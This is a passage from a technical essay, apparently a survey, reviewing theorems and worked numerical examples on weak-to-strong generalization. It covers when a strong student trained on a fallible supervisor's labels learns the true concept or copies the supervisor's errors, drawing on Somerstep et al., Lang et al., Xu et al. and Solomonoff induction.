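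Suppose the true concept is one of 2^20 equally probable concepts, and the supervisor has 12 of the 20 bits needed to identify it. That leaves 2^8 = 256 equally probable concepts, so a student that relies on the labels has at best a 1 in 256 chance of choosing correctly. If each label is flipped at random with 20% probability, conveying the 12 bits takes at least about 43 labels. Once the student has those bits, even millions more labels add nothing about the truth, though they can still make the student more likely to copy the supervisor's systematic errors.

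A supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how many bits about the concept its labels can provide. Suppose the 256 remaining concepts agree on 95% of questions and the supervisor answers the other 5% by tossing a coin. It is 97.5% accurate, but its labels will never show which of the 256 is right. A supervisor that labels by the correct concept but randomly flips 20% of its labels is only 80% accurate, yet its labels provide all 20 bits if the student gets enough of them.

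### How the student can still know more

The data-processing inequality does not rule out weak-to-strong learning, because it limits only the information that reaches the student through the supervisor, and the student also gets information from pretraining. The labels have to indicate *which* concept the trainers want, and the student can apply that concept using knowledge the supervisor lacks. For example, a supervisor that labels "whales are fish" as true can still convey that the task is to judge whether statements are true.

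The correct answers to 1,000 new yes/no questions contain up to 1,000 bits. A student that received 20 bits from the labels might answer all of them correctly, because its pretrained knowledge supplies the rest.

Ebtekar and colleagues treat a description as a pointer whose length depends on what the reader already has. To convey the text of *Hamlet*, one could send the whole play, a compressed file, a download command or just the words "Text of Hamlet". The last is enough for someone who knows the play by heart. Similarly, the 20 bits are a pointer to a concept that the pretrained student can already apply. A student without that knowledge would have to get the answers themselves from the labels, and could not tell which were right.

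Pretraining can shorten the pointer to the imitator too, if it teaches the student to predict the supervisor's mistakes.

### Why experience alone cannot supply a prior

This account depends on a prior that favours useful concepts, and no-free-lunch theorems show that data alone cannot justify such a prior. A student that starts with equal probabilities for every possible function learns nothing about the questions it hasn't seen, as in the earlier example with whole numbers from 0 to 18. Testing doesn't avoid the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who repeatedly draws a random rule that fits the training data until one also passes a test on held-out questions. That rule's answers to all other questions are still random.

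They also describe a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from inputs to answers. A creature survives each day only if it gives the right answer, so after three days every survivor answers the three tested inputs correctly. If the original population contained all functions equally often, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day. The original population corresponds to the prior, and natural selection corresponds to Bayes' rule.

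Choosing a small set of concepts isn't enough either. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) examines the standard argument for simplicity, which uses the VC dimension, the largest number of questions on which the concepts in a set can produce every possible combination of answers. A lower dimension gives a better guarantee that the fit on training data will carry over to new data. But Ebtekar and colleagues note that reversing every concept's answers to any chosen group of questions leaves the VC dimension unchanged. The dimension measures how flexible the set is, not how sensible its concepts are, and a small set of strange concepts may fit the training data badly.

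The meta-learning version of the theorem covers a learner that has already solved many other problems. If we number the possible functions, the past problems form a list of numbers, and predicting the next problem means predicting the next number. When every continuation of the list is equally probable, even a learner that knows the past problems completely learns nothing from them about the next one.

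A learner can escape this conclusion by assuming that the problems share a source. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) treats the prior as an objective distribution from which the environment draws tasks, so a learner that sees enough tasks can estimate that distribution. This is a plausible description of how pretraining helps, but the assumption that the next task comes from the same distribution is itself a prior belief, which the earlier tasks cannot establish.

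In an example from AI safety, Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise, where the condition can be any that holds throughout training and fails afterwards. Every safe answer in training is also saferous, so the data fit both descriptions equally well. Similarly, if the trainers use only questions the supervisor gets right, the labels fit both the true concept and the imitator.

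### Simplicity relative to what the learner already has

A common response is to favour simple concepts. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, takes this to its limit by making Bayesian predictions with a prior over all computer programs, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. For any sequence of data, the total log loss of a Bayesian mixture of predictors such as this one exceeds that of each component by at most log2(1/w) bits, where w is the component's prior weight. A predictor's total log loss is log2(1/p), where p is the probability it assigned to the whole sequence.

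This applies to a single concept and to any labels, without averaging over the prior. In the running example, with η = 0.2, comparing the student with the true concept limits its total loss over n labels to 20 + 0.722n bits, and comparing it with the imitator limits the loss to 120 + 0.322n bits. The two limits are equal at 250 labels, the same threshold as before. Beyond that, the imitator gives the stricter limit, so a student that predicts the labels well has to resemble the imitator.

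The length of a program depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure it relative to an "information vantage point", a universal computer with access to everything the learner already has. For a pretrained student, this can include the training data or the model's weights. A concept that would take billions of bits to write from scratch may then take only 20.

Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction from this vantage point with any rival predictor. Up to a constant that depends only on the choice of reference computer,

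extra log loss ≤ information the rival's program contains about the data, beyond what the learner already has

A rival can therefore win by a large margin only if its program already contains information about the data. Earlier bounds used the length of the rival's program, which can be misleading. A program that includes an endless string of random bits is infinitely long but may contain almost no information about the data.

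A second theorem applies when a short program generates the rival from the learner's existing information and some random numbers. On average, the rival can then contain only about as many bits of new information about the data as there are bits in the program. A procedure can make information easier to use but cannot create information about unseen data. The theorem is a counterpart, for individual strings, of the data-processing inequality.

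If the data are weak labels, however, the theorem guarantees good prediction of the *supervisor*. The student could instead treat the weak labels as background information and start afresh on the answers the trainers want. Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner that has predicted a long run of zeros becomes almost certain that the next symbol is zero, whereas a learner given the same zeros as background to a new problem always assigns at least a fixed minimum probability to a one. A student that starts afresh could similarly keep some weight on answers that differ from the supervisor's, but it could not learn from the weak labels which source the trainers intend.

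### Objections to simplicity priors

Rathmanner and Hutter call Solomonoff induction a "gold standard" for inductive reasoning. Ebtekar and colleagues list McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg among those who dispute this.

One objection is that "simple" has no fixed meaning. For any prior, someone can design a language in which the most probable strings have the shortest descriptions. Even Solomonoff priors can distribute their probability arbitrarily over sequences of any chosen finite length. Anyone who says that real data have low complexity therefore faces a question that Ebtekar and colleagues take from Sterkenburg: low relative to what, and why?

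Ebtekar and colleagues answer the first part with the learner's own information. On the second, they follow the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who defends induction by comparing it with the methods we could actually use. We need not worry about losing to a predictor that contains next year's sports results, because nobody can build one today. A critic can reply that this only justifies the method relative to the available alternatives and gives no reason to expect any of them to succeed. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this. They can be sure that no realistic rival will do much better than their ideal learner, but not that the learner will predict accurately.

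The critics object on practical grounds that no computer can run Solomonoff induction. For every predictor a computer can run, another that takes about as long to compute confidently predicts the opposite and can beat it by an unlimited margin on some sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues treat their learner as an idealisation and cite early evidence that neural networks resemble it. In wide networks, for example, a disproportionately large share of parameter settings produces functions that much narrower networks can also compute. They say it is not yet known whether this bias extends to short programs in general.

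The guarantee also covers only log loss, whereas weak-to-strong experiments usually count right and wrong answers. On a specially constructed sequence, a Solomonoff predictor that must pick 0 or 1 at each step is wrong every time, while at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, but they have no general bound on the number of mistakes.

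Even where a simplicity prior applies, its advantage may be modest. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that there is a "(possibly small) free lunch" when problems come from a Solomonoff prior, but describes even the best algorithm as unlikely to perform well without good training data.

In weak-to-strong learning, a preference for simplicity helps only if the truth is simpler than the imitator relative to what the student has learned. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a diagnostic for a related problem, in which an image classifier identifies water birds by the water in the background. They ask whether an ideal learner with the same information would make the same mistake. If it wouldn't, a better algorithm might also avoid the mistake. If it would, people have to supply the information that leads to a better answer. In weak-to-strong training, that information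 could be a few reliable labels on questions the supervisor gets wrong.

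## Theorems for language models treated as mixtures of concepts

One group of theorems treats the pretrained model as a weighted mixture of concepts, and the examples in its prompt as evidence that changes the weights. Under these assumptions, training the strong model directly on the weak labels ("weak training") never fully removes the supervisor's systematic errors. In "label refinement", trainers show the strong model some weak labels as examples, have it answer the questions afresh, and train it on those answers. This can remove the errors, but the guarantee holds only because the concept that imitates the supervisor, errors included, has zero prior probability.

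### Examples in a prompt as evidence

If a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", the language model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this ability to the structure of the pretraining text. In their model, each document starts with a concept drawn from a prior, such as the usual order of a short biography (name, nationality, occupation), and the concept then governs which words follow which. Formally, a concept is the table of transition probabilities in a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a word from each. A network that predicts such documents perfectly has to infer the concept from the words so far. Its prediction is therefore an average over concepts:

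P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The last factor is the posterior. If it concentrates on one concept as examples accumulate, the model in effect selects that concept, although its network weights stay the same.

Prompts don't look like pretraining documents, though. A biography seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples are improbable and could distort the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that the posterior still settles on the right concept if the examples favor it over every rival by more than the joins can distort the odds. If the joins can distort the odds by up to 3 bits per example and a rival predicts each example 5 bits worse on average, at least 2 bits of evidence per example remain on average. Longer examples help because each extra word can add evidence while the distortion from a join stays the same.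 The proof also assumes that the right concept has a prior above zero and generated all the examples, so it doesn't cover labels from a fallible supervisor.

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a related account by Wang and colleagues, who compare in-context learning to finding the topic of a text. Their simplified version ignores the joins between examples and treats the examples as independent, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times one likelihood per example, as in the running example. The survey also reports an error bound of log(N)/τ for a mixture of N components and a prompt of length τ. Doubling the number of components adds only a constant to the numerator, just as it adds one bit to the information needed to single out a concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) examines empirically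 how closely large models follow this arithmetic.

### A supervisor with the right concept and the wrong details

In 2024, Somerstep and colleagues applied this model to weak-to-strong learning. In one of their examples, the trainers want a strong model to talk like a pirate and still get its facts right. Their supervisor, the small model Falcon-7B, talks like a pirate but names John Wayne, instead of Paul Newman, as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. The concept is the persona, so the supervisor has the right concept but applies it badly.

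In the theorems, each concept is a linear rule with its own vector of weights. A question is a list of d numbers between −1 and 1, and a concept's answer is the weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise of variance σ². The strong model starts with a prior over these concepts, and the trainers want it to use only the true one. A *noisy* supervisor has the true concept's vector but adds extra noise to its answers, while a *biased* supervisor has a different vector.

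The concept vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other. The biased supervisor's vector has an overlap (inner product) between 0 and 1 with the true concept's vector and no overlap with any rival's. Error here means the squared distance between vectors. The calculations below use an overlap of 0.6 and a supervisor's vector of length one, so the supervisor's error is 0.8. The error in the answers is a third of the squared distance, a constant factor that is left out of the theorems.

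The theorems depend on the assumption that the desired behaviour is a weighted average of the concepts' answers. Somerstep and colleagues call this the convex hull assumption, because the convex hull is the set of all such averages. This means the strong model already has the ability, and training only has to change how much weight each concept gets.

To see why this helps, suppose trainers could inspect each concept's answers separately. They could then replace the weak labels with the nearest point in the hull, removing the part of the supervisor's error that no mixture of concepts can reproduce. With 1,000 rival concepts and plenty of labels, this would cut the squared error from 0.8 to 0.16. Some error would remain because the nearest mixture gives the true concept only about 60% of the weight. Real trainers cannot see the concepts separately, so Somerstep and colleagues offer this only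 as an analogy for refinement.

### Why weak training keeps the supervisor's errors

Somerstep and colleagues model weak training as a compromise. The student fits the weak labels, but a penalty holds it near the original strong model, much as short training runs and explicit penalties do in practice. It minimises

average squared error on the weak labels + κ × squared distance from the original model

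where κ is the strength of the penalty. In the published definition, the second term has a minus sign and a factor of one half. The minus sign must be a slip, because it would reward the student for moving away from the original model. With inputs scaled to unit variance and κ = 1, the student would end up as far beyond the supervisor's vector as that vector is from the original model. From κ = 2 upwards, the objective would have no minimum. The proof in the appendix uses a plus sign, which gives, on average,

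student = γ × supervisor + (1 − γ) × original model, where γ = 1/(1 + κ)

Here "original model" means the average of its concept vectors, weighted by their priors. The student's expected squared error is then at least

γ² × supervisor's squared error + (1 − γ)² × original model's squared error + γ(1 − γ) × (1 − P(c*)) × (1 − overlap)

The last term is never negative, so the two errors cannot cancel each other. (Expanding the square makes this term twice as large. The proof drops the factor of 2, which leaves the bound valid but loose.)

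Suppose there are 1,000 rival concepts, each as probable as the true one. The supervisor's squared error is 0.8 and the original model's is about 1. With no penalty, the student copies the supervisor, so its error is also 0.8. The best compromise, γ = 0.6, gives an exact error of 0.64. Weak training can therefore produce a student that beats both its supervisor and the original model, even in a framework built to show the limits of such training, though more labels will not reduce the error below 0.64.

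A noisy supervisor does less harm. Without a penalty, the student still converges on the true concept but needs more labels, about four times as many if the supervisor's extra noise quadruples the total variance. This matches the earlier contrast between random flips and systematic errors.

The lower bound also assumes that the supervisor's vector has no overlap with any rival's. If it had negative overlap with the rivals that dominate the original model, the two errors would partly cancel, and a compromise could do better than the bound allows.

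### What label refinement guarantees

In refinement, the trainers put n weakly labelled examples into the strong model's prompt, ask it the remaining training questions, collect m new answers, and fine-tune the model on those answers. In the pirate example, GPT-3.5 adopted the persona from such a prompt and correctly named Paul Newman.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the expected error after refinement is at most

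dσ²/m + Σ ( P(rival) / P(c*) ) × e^(−nρ)

The term dσ²/m is the usual error from estimating d numbers from m noisy answers, and it shrinks as m grows. The sum over all rival concepts limits how much weight remains on them after n examples. The rate ρ is overlap²/(36σ²) for a biased supervisor and 1/16 divided by the total noise variance for a noisy one.

With an overlap of 0.6 and σ² = 1, ρ is 0.01. If the rivals together are 1,000 times as probable as the true concept, bringing the sum below 0.01 takes about 1,150 examples. If they are a million times as probable, roughly as in the running example, it takes about 1,840. A thousandfold reduction in the true concept's prior therefore costs only 690 more examples, or 69 per bit. The supervisor's quality matters much more:

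| Overlap with the true concept | ρ | Examples, prior ratio 1,000 | Examples, prior ratio 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.028 | 410 | 660 |
| 0.6 | 0.010 | 1,150 | 1,840 |
| 0.3 | 0.0025 | 4,610 | 7,370 |
| 0.1 | 0.00028 | 41,400 | 66,300 |

Halving the overlap quadruples the number of examples, and with no overlap the bound never falls.

The logarithmic dependence on the prior follows from Bayes' rule. The counts are less trustworthy, because the theorem leaves its constant factor unspecified and the proof handles some constants loosely. A direct calculation from the same assumptions gives average evidence of overlap/(3σ²) per example against any one rival. At an overlap of 0.6, that is 0.2 natural units, or 0.29 bits. If a single rival started out 1,000 times as probable as the truth, the odds would reach 100 to 1 in the truth's favour after about 58 examples rather than 1,150.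 Part of the difference arises because the theorem bounds an average that includes unlucky prompts.

Somerstep and colleagues also propose a variant, but prove no theorem about it. The strong model first reads weakly labelled examples and describes the concept in one sentence, such as "friendly and engaging, using relatable examples", and then answers the questions with only that description as a guide. One sentence can describe the persona but not a long list of factual mistakes, so the variant may protect against the full imitator in a way that a prompt full of raw examples does not. The strong model could still pick up an error pattern that has a short description.

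### The missing imitator

More weak examples never hurt in the refinement theorem, whereas in the running example they eventually make the student copy its supervisor. This is because weak training searches over all possible vectors, including the supervisor's, while refinement chooses only among the concepts in the strong model's mixture. Somerstep and colleagues give none of these concepts the supervisor's vector, so copying the supervisor has a prior probability of zero. As in the earlier results on misspecification, the posterior settles on the candidate closest to the source of the labels. Here that is the true concept, whose squared distance from the supervisor's vector is 0.8, compared with 2 for every other concept.

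Suppose we put the imitator back by adding the supervisor's vector to the mixture as one more concept, with the running example's priors of 2^-20 for the truth and 2^-120 for the imitator. Each weak example then shifts the odds towards the imitator by 0.19 bits on average. The true concept makes up a 20-bit deficit against an ordinary rival after about 69 examples, but the imitator becomes as probable as the true concept after about 520. The student would therefore start copying its supervisor long before the 1,840 examples that the theorem's guarantee requires for a prior ratio of a million.

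In their 2025 follow-up, Somerstep and colleagues defend a similar restriction by arguing that one can't reasonably expect a base model to know the exact bias in the weak labels. This is a fair point about exact imitation, but the posterior concentrates on the concept closest to the weak labels, and an approximate imitator can be closer than the true concept. With the numbers above, any concept whose overlap with the supervisor's vector exceeds 0.6 will eventually overtake the true concept. At an overlap of 0.7, it gains about 0.05 bits per example on the true concept.

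Somerstep and colleagues come close to acknowledging this in the appendix to their 2024 paper, where they extend refinement to the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues. The refined answer converges on the right one if the weak examples distinguish the true concept from its rivals by more than the combined effect of the supervisor's errors and the joins. They add an assumption to exclude cases such as a supervisor whose text looks exactly like the strong model's under a different concept. They call such a case "obviously problematic for concept inference", and an imitator is a concept of this kind.

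Excluding every such concept seems unrealistic for a model pretrained on human text. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is false but common, and a model that predicts human writing well has to give it some probability in contexts where people would repeat it. If concepts correspond to kinds of document, "what people commonly believe" is a natural concept. It would approximate a human supervisor well on any question where the supervisor shares a popular misconception.

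A strong model is less likely to represent a small model's errors, as Burns and colleagues pointed out. But a pretraining corpus that contains a small model's output also contains examples of its mistakes. The prior probability of the concept that imitates the small model might still be tiny, but the theorem requires it to be zero.

A subtler rival concept has the supervisor's error rate but not its particular errors. The strong model may know that Paul Newman played Billy the Kid, so wrong answers in the prompt suggest an author who is careless with facts. Suppose a careful pirate errs on 1% of questions, a careless one errs on 20%, and both make the same kinds of mistakes. If a fifth of the examples are wrong, each example favours the careless pirate by an average of 0.62 bits, so about 16 examples overcome a prior disadvantage of 10 bits. The student would then get a fifth of its refined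 labels wrong, though its most probable answer to each question could still be right.

The theorem also excludes the careless pirate, because every concept in the mixture has the same noise σ². Letting the student raise its estimate of the noise would do little harm in linear regression, where the extra errors average out. They might not average out in text, because a careless author's mistakes may follow a pattern.

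### Why the follow-up finds both methods inconsistent

The 2025 follow-up uses a more general mixture, in which concepts can be nonlinear and the desired behaviour can combine several of them. The strong model already answers correctly under any given concept, and the trainers want it to use each concept with the right frequency. Somerstep and colleagues show that neither weak training nor refinement is consistent, meaning that neither converges on the desired behaviour as the data grow.

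For weak training, the reason is the same as before. The student converges on a compromise between the original model, which uses the concepts with the wrong frequencies, and the supervisor, which has the wrong content. A compromise between two biased sources is correct only if their errors happen to cancel. (The published bound omits a square on one of its weights, which affects its size but not this conclusion.)

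Refinement gets the content right, because every refined answer comes from one of the strong model's own concepts, but the frequencies can still be wrong. Suppose the trainers want one persona for 70% of answers and another for 30%, and the weak examples lead the student to mistake each persona for the other 10% of the time. The first persona then appears in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the refined labels. Collecting more refined labels brings the observed frequency closer to 66%, not 70%.

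Trainers can also refine labels one at a time, by showing the strong model a question with its weak answer and asking for a correction. Somerstep and colleagues calculate that the weight on a wrong concept falls exponentially with the squared gap between the weak answers expected under that concept and under the right one. Correction therefore works well only on questions where the concepts lead to very different answers.

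This negative result is consistent with the 2024 theorem, in which refinement's error can shrink to zero, because the two results let different quantities grow. In the 2024 theorem, the number of examples *in each prompt* increases and the rivals' weight vanishes exponentially, whereas the 2025 result fixes that number and lets the datasets grow. With a prior ratio of 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, prompts of 1,150 examples leave a term of 0.01 in the bound. Another 460 examples per prompt would reduce it a hundredfold, but another million refined labels would not reduce it at all. At 100 tokens an example, 1,150 examples fill 115,000 tokens of prompt, so the number of examples per prompt cannot grow indefinitely in practice.

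The follow-up also drops the earlier theorem's assumption that the supervisor's answers under a concept match what the strong model expects weak answers under that concept to look like. When they differ, the labels can resemble those of a rival concept. In the linear model, if the supervisor's vector has an overlap of 0.3 with the true concept and 0.6 with a rival, the labels favour the rival by 0.14 bits per example, and longer prompts then make the error worse. The 2024 theorem avoids this by setting the supervisor's overlap with every rival to zero.

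### Taking frequencies from the supervisor and content from the strong model

Somerstep and colleagues show that a consistent procedure exists in their framework. They call it latent concept identification, and it keeps only the information that each model can be trusted to supply:

1. Fit a mixture to the strong model's data, to estimate its concepts and what it answers under each.
2. Fit another mixture to the weak labels, to estimate the supervisor's concepts and how often it uses each.
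3. Match each of the supervisor's concepts to the nearest one from the strong model's data.
4. Combine the strong model's answers with the supervisor's frequencies.

Suppose the strong model talks like a pirate 1% of the time and the supervisor always does. The supervisor's mixture has a single component, which matches the strong model's pirate component. The resulting model always talks like a pirate and uses the strong model's knowledge of films. The mention of John Wayne in the weak labels does not carry over, because the procedure takes only the persona's frequency from those labels.

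The procedure works only if different sets of concepts never produce the same distribution of answers. For linear rules, it is enough that no concept's vector is a weighted sum of the others. The conditions for hidden Markov models are much stronger. Documents must be able to run to any length, and each hidden state must have at least one "anchor word" that no other state emits. Somerstep and colleagues call the anchor-word condition fairly strong. Natural language may not satisfy it, since most words occur in many contexts.

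The matching step needs a separate condition because fitting a mixture recovers its components without identifying which is which. Ideally, the trainers also have the weak model's answers from before its alignment, which show how it expresses each of the strong model's concepts. In that case, alignment must have changed the weak model's version of each concept only slightly, and by less than the distance to its version of any other concept. Without those earlier answers, the trainers can compare the supervisor's concepts directly with the strong model's.

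Even when these conditions hold, learning can be slow. In one class of regression mixtures that Somerstep and colleagues cite, the upper bound on the error in the estimated concepts is inversely proportional to the eighth root of the smaller dataset's size, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving that bound would take 256 times as much data, or 4 or 16 times as much under more favourable conditions. The procedure also requires a complete statistical fit of both models. Somerstep and colleagues present it as proof that current methods can be improved, not as something trainers could apply to a task such as mathematical reasoning.

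The imitator would make this procedure fail too. If one of the strong model's concepts reproduced the supervisor's answers, including the errors, that concept would be closest to the weak labels in a direct comparison. The procedure would then match the supervisor to that concept and give the concept the frequency meant for the true one. The matching condition rules this out by requiring every wrong concept to be further from the weak labels than the true one. Consistency, like the 2024 guarantee, therefore depends on the strong model having no concept that imitates its supervisor well.

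## Proofs that training on weak labels can beat the supervisor

A student trained directly on weak labels can outperform its supervisor even when the student's prior gives some weight to imitating the supervisor. Researchers have proved this for several simplified kinds of student. In each proof, the supervisor's errors are harder to learn than the truth because the student cannot represent them, they conflict with the student's answers to similar questions, they vary from one supervisor to the next, or they depend on features that the student's prior makes unlikely.

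### A student with a Gaussian prior

Suppose each question consists of two numbers, and a concept is a rule that computes the answer as a weighted sum of the two. The true concept has weights (1, 0), so it uses only the first number. The supervisor's weights are (1, 0.8), so its squared error, the squared distance between its weights and the true ones, is 0.64. The student's prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, with variance 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. A second weight of 0.8 is therefore possible but very improbable under the prior.

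The student assumes that each label contains random noise. Let s be the variance of this noise divided by the number of labels. If the two numbers are uncorrelated and have variance one, the student's posterior mean for a weight with prior variance v is

v / (v + s) × the supervisor's weight

With a noise variance of 1, the student learns as follows:

| Labels | s | First weight | Second weight | Squared error |
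|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

After ten labels, the student has learned most of the truth and very little of the supervisor's error. More labels then raise the student's error toward the supervisor's 0.64.

We can restate these numbers exactly in terms of the prior advantage described earlier. A continuous prior gives every single vector probability zero, so we compare probability densities. The prior density at the truth is 2^46 times the density at the imitator, and each label reduces this advantage by 0.46 bits on average. The two posterior densities are therefore equal after 100 labels, when the student's second weight is 0.40, halfway between the truth's and the imitator's. The student moves gradually towards the imitator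 instead of switching abruptly, because every partial imitator, such as (1, 0.1), is also a candidate.

The result depends on the unequal variances. If both weights had the same prior variance, the student would shrink both by the same factor, and its error could never fall below 0.39. Somerstep and colleagues modelled weak training with a penalty equal in all directions, which helps explain why their result was more pessimistic.

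### Errors the student cannot represent

If the second weight had prior variance zero, the student would learn (1, 0) and stay there however many labels it received. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* generalises this case. The strong model has a fixed internal representation of each question, and fine-tuning chooses a function of that representation from a convex set, in which any weighted average of two members is also a member. All linear functions form such a set. The set contains the truth, and the student picks the member with the smallest average squared distance from the weak labels. With unlimited labels,

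student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's.

The proof is geometric. The student's function is the member of the set closest to the supervisor. Because the set is convex, a small step from the student towards the truth stays inside it, so the step cannot lead closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student between the directions to the truth and to the supervisor is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

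For example, a supervisor with weights (0.9, 0.8) has an error of 0.65. A student that can use only the first number learns (0.9, 0). The misfit is 0.64 and the student's error is 0.01. The student copies the supervisor's error in the first weight but not the error in the second, which it cannot represent.

In Bayesian terms, this student's prior puts zero mass on everything outside the set. This description is exact in the limit of unlimited labels if the student assumes normally distributed noise, because the KL divergence is then proportional to squared distance. The posterior settles on the member of the set closest to the supervisor, regardless of the prior's shape inside the set. If the set contains the imitator, the student learns it, so the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain.

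A second theorem allows the truth to lie slightly outside the set and the number of labels to be finite, but it adds error terms. If the best member of the set has squared error e, one term is of order √e, so even an e of 0.0001 could add an error of order 0.01. The terms for finite data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also proposes choosing among supervisors by the difference between their error and the misfit. A large misfit alone doesn't make a supervisor a good choice. A supervisor with weights (0.5, 1.2) has a misfit of 1.44, more than twice that of the supervisor above, but its student ends with an error of 0.25. Trainers need some correct labels to measure the supervisor's true error and calculate the difference.

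### Errors that conflict with similar questions

Lang and colleagues assume that the student treats similar questions alike, but not that it is completely unable to represent the supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor labels five wordings of the question whether whales are fish and gets one wrong. A student that gives all five the same answer mismatches one label if it answers correctly and four if it copies the error. If each mismatch counts 2 bits against an answer, the labels favour the correct one by 6 bits.

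Two conditions make this precise. Each question has a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases, and a student is *robust* at a question if it gives all the neighbours the same answer. The second condition, *expansion*, requires correctly and wrongly labelled questions to be well connected. It applies to any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled questions that some possible student answers correctly and robustly. If the group makes up a share u of all correctly labelled questions, its neighbours must include more than a share c × u of all wrongly labelled questions. A higher c means the supervisor's errors are more mixed in with its correct answers.

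For a student that is robust everywhere and mismatches a share d of the weak labels, the bound is

true error ≤ d + ε × (1 − 1.5c)

The theorem applies separately to each group of questions with the same true answer, and ε is the weak error rate within that group. It also limits how large d may be. Without expansion, only the earlier bound of d + ε is available. At ε = 0.2 and c = 1, a student that makes no errors has d = 0.2, and expansion lowers its error bound from 40% to 10%. A concept that copied the supervisor and also treated neighbours alike would have d = 0 and an error bound of −10%. Error rates can't be negative, so no such concept can exist under these conditions.

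Describing the theorem in terms of prior mass is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns a student that training has already produced and does not explain why training would produce a robust one. A matching prior would give almost no mass to concepts that answer close paraphrases differently. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that usually give the same answer to an input and most of its neighbours. This assumption is more realistic, but the proof requires a stricter form of expansion.

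The proof applies better to errors that depend on a question's wording than to errors about the underlying fact. A supervisor that classifies whales as fish will probably get all five wordings wrong. The nearby labels then agree, so nothing in them would lead the student to a different answer.

Lang and colleagues tested their conditions on film reviews. Their supervisor was a rule that called a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of the features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. The figures for the reviews that the rule labelled are the worst of five training runs:

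| True answer | Measured expansion c | Supervisor's error | Error bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected errors on the negative reviews but not on the positive ones, as the bounds suggested. On unlabelled reviews, its error rates were 16% and 29%, respectively. A theorem also covers this gain, provided that each large group of unlabelled questions has enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones.

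A student that classifies reviews by word counts alone might learn nothing beyond the rule. It can fit every label by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible", in which case it copies the rule where the rule applies and guesses elsewhere. The improvement over the rule therefore came from the pretrained features. However, the researchers could estimate c only by a heuristic search, and they needed the correct answers to separate the supervisor's correct labels from its wrong ones.

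### Errors that vary between supervisors

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the requirement that the student's functions form a convex set, which classifiers usually violate. They average over many random training runs of both models and obtain

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + residual

The residual disappears if the student gives the same answers as its "posterior-mean teacher", the average of all the supervisors that could have produced this particular student. "Posterior" here means the distribution of supervisors given the student, not the distribution of concepts given the labels, so the result doesn't translate directly into a statement about prior mass.

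Suppose half of all supervisors have weights (1, 0.8) and half have (1, −0.8), and the student ends at (1, 0) whichever supervisor it gets. The student then matches the average supervisor, and its gain is the full misfit of 0.64. If every supervisor instead has weights (1, 0.8), the average supervisor does too, so a student that matches it copies its own supervisor and has no misfit and no gain. Matching the average supervisor therefore removes errors that vary between supervisors but not errors they share. Since the average supervisor can't be computed directly in practice, Xu and colleagues suggest approximating it by combining the labels of several supervisors.

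In another example, a larger student gets closer to the average supervisor. The supervisor is a linear function of k numbers, and its weights vary around a shared vector with variance B. The student is a much wider network that trains only its last layer, by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). With fixed random features, the ridge solution is exactly the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. If the number of labels is a fraction γ of k, the residual vanishes as the models grow, and the misfit approaches B × (1 − γ). With B = 1 and γ = 0.25, the student's squared error is 0.75 lower than the supervisor's.

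That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the supervisor's answers are almost pure noise of variance B when k is large. The shared vector has bounded length in this example, and the scaling of the inputs makes its contribution to the answers vanish as k grows. The student improves on its supervisor by copying only a quarter of the noise. A rule that always answered zero would beat the supervisor by 1, which is more than the student does, so the student would have done better with no labels.

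For classification, the bound also includes the entropy (uncertainty) of the student's predictions, so confident predictions make a gain more likely. Xu and colleagues therefore examine reverse cross-entropy, a loss that swaps the roles of the student's and supervisor's probabilities. If the supervisor gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student gives the same probabilities, while reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student gives the more probable answer 100%. The reverse loss stops the student from copying the supervisor's uncertainty, but the student still learns the wrong answer wherever the supervisor favours it.

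### A student that could copy exactly but doesn't

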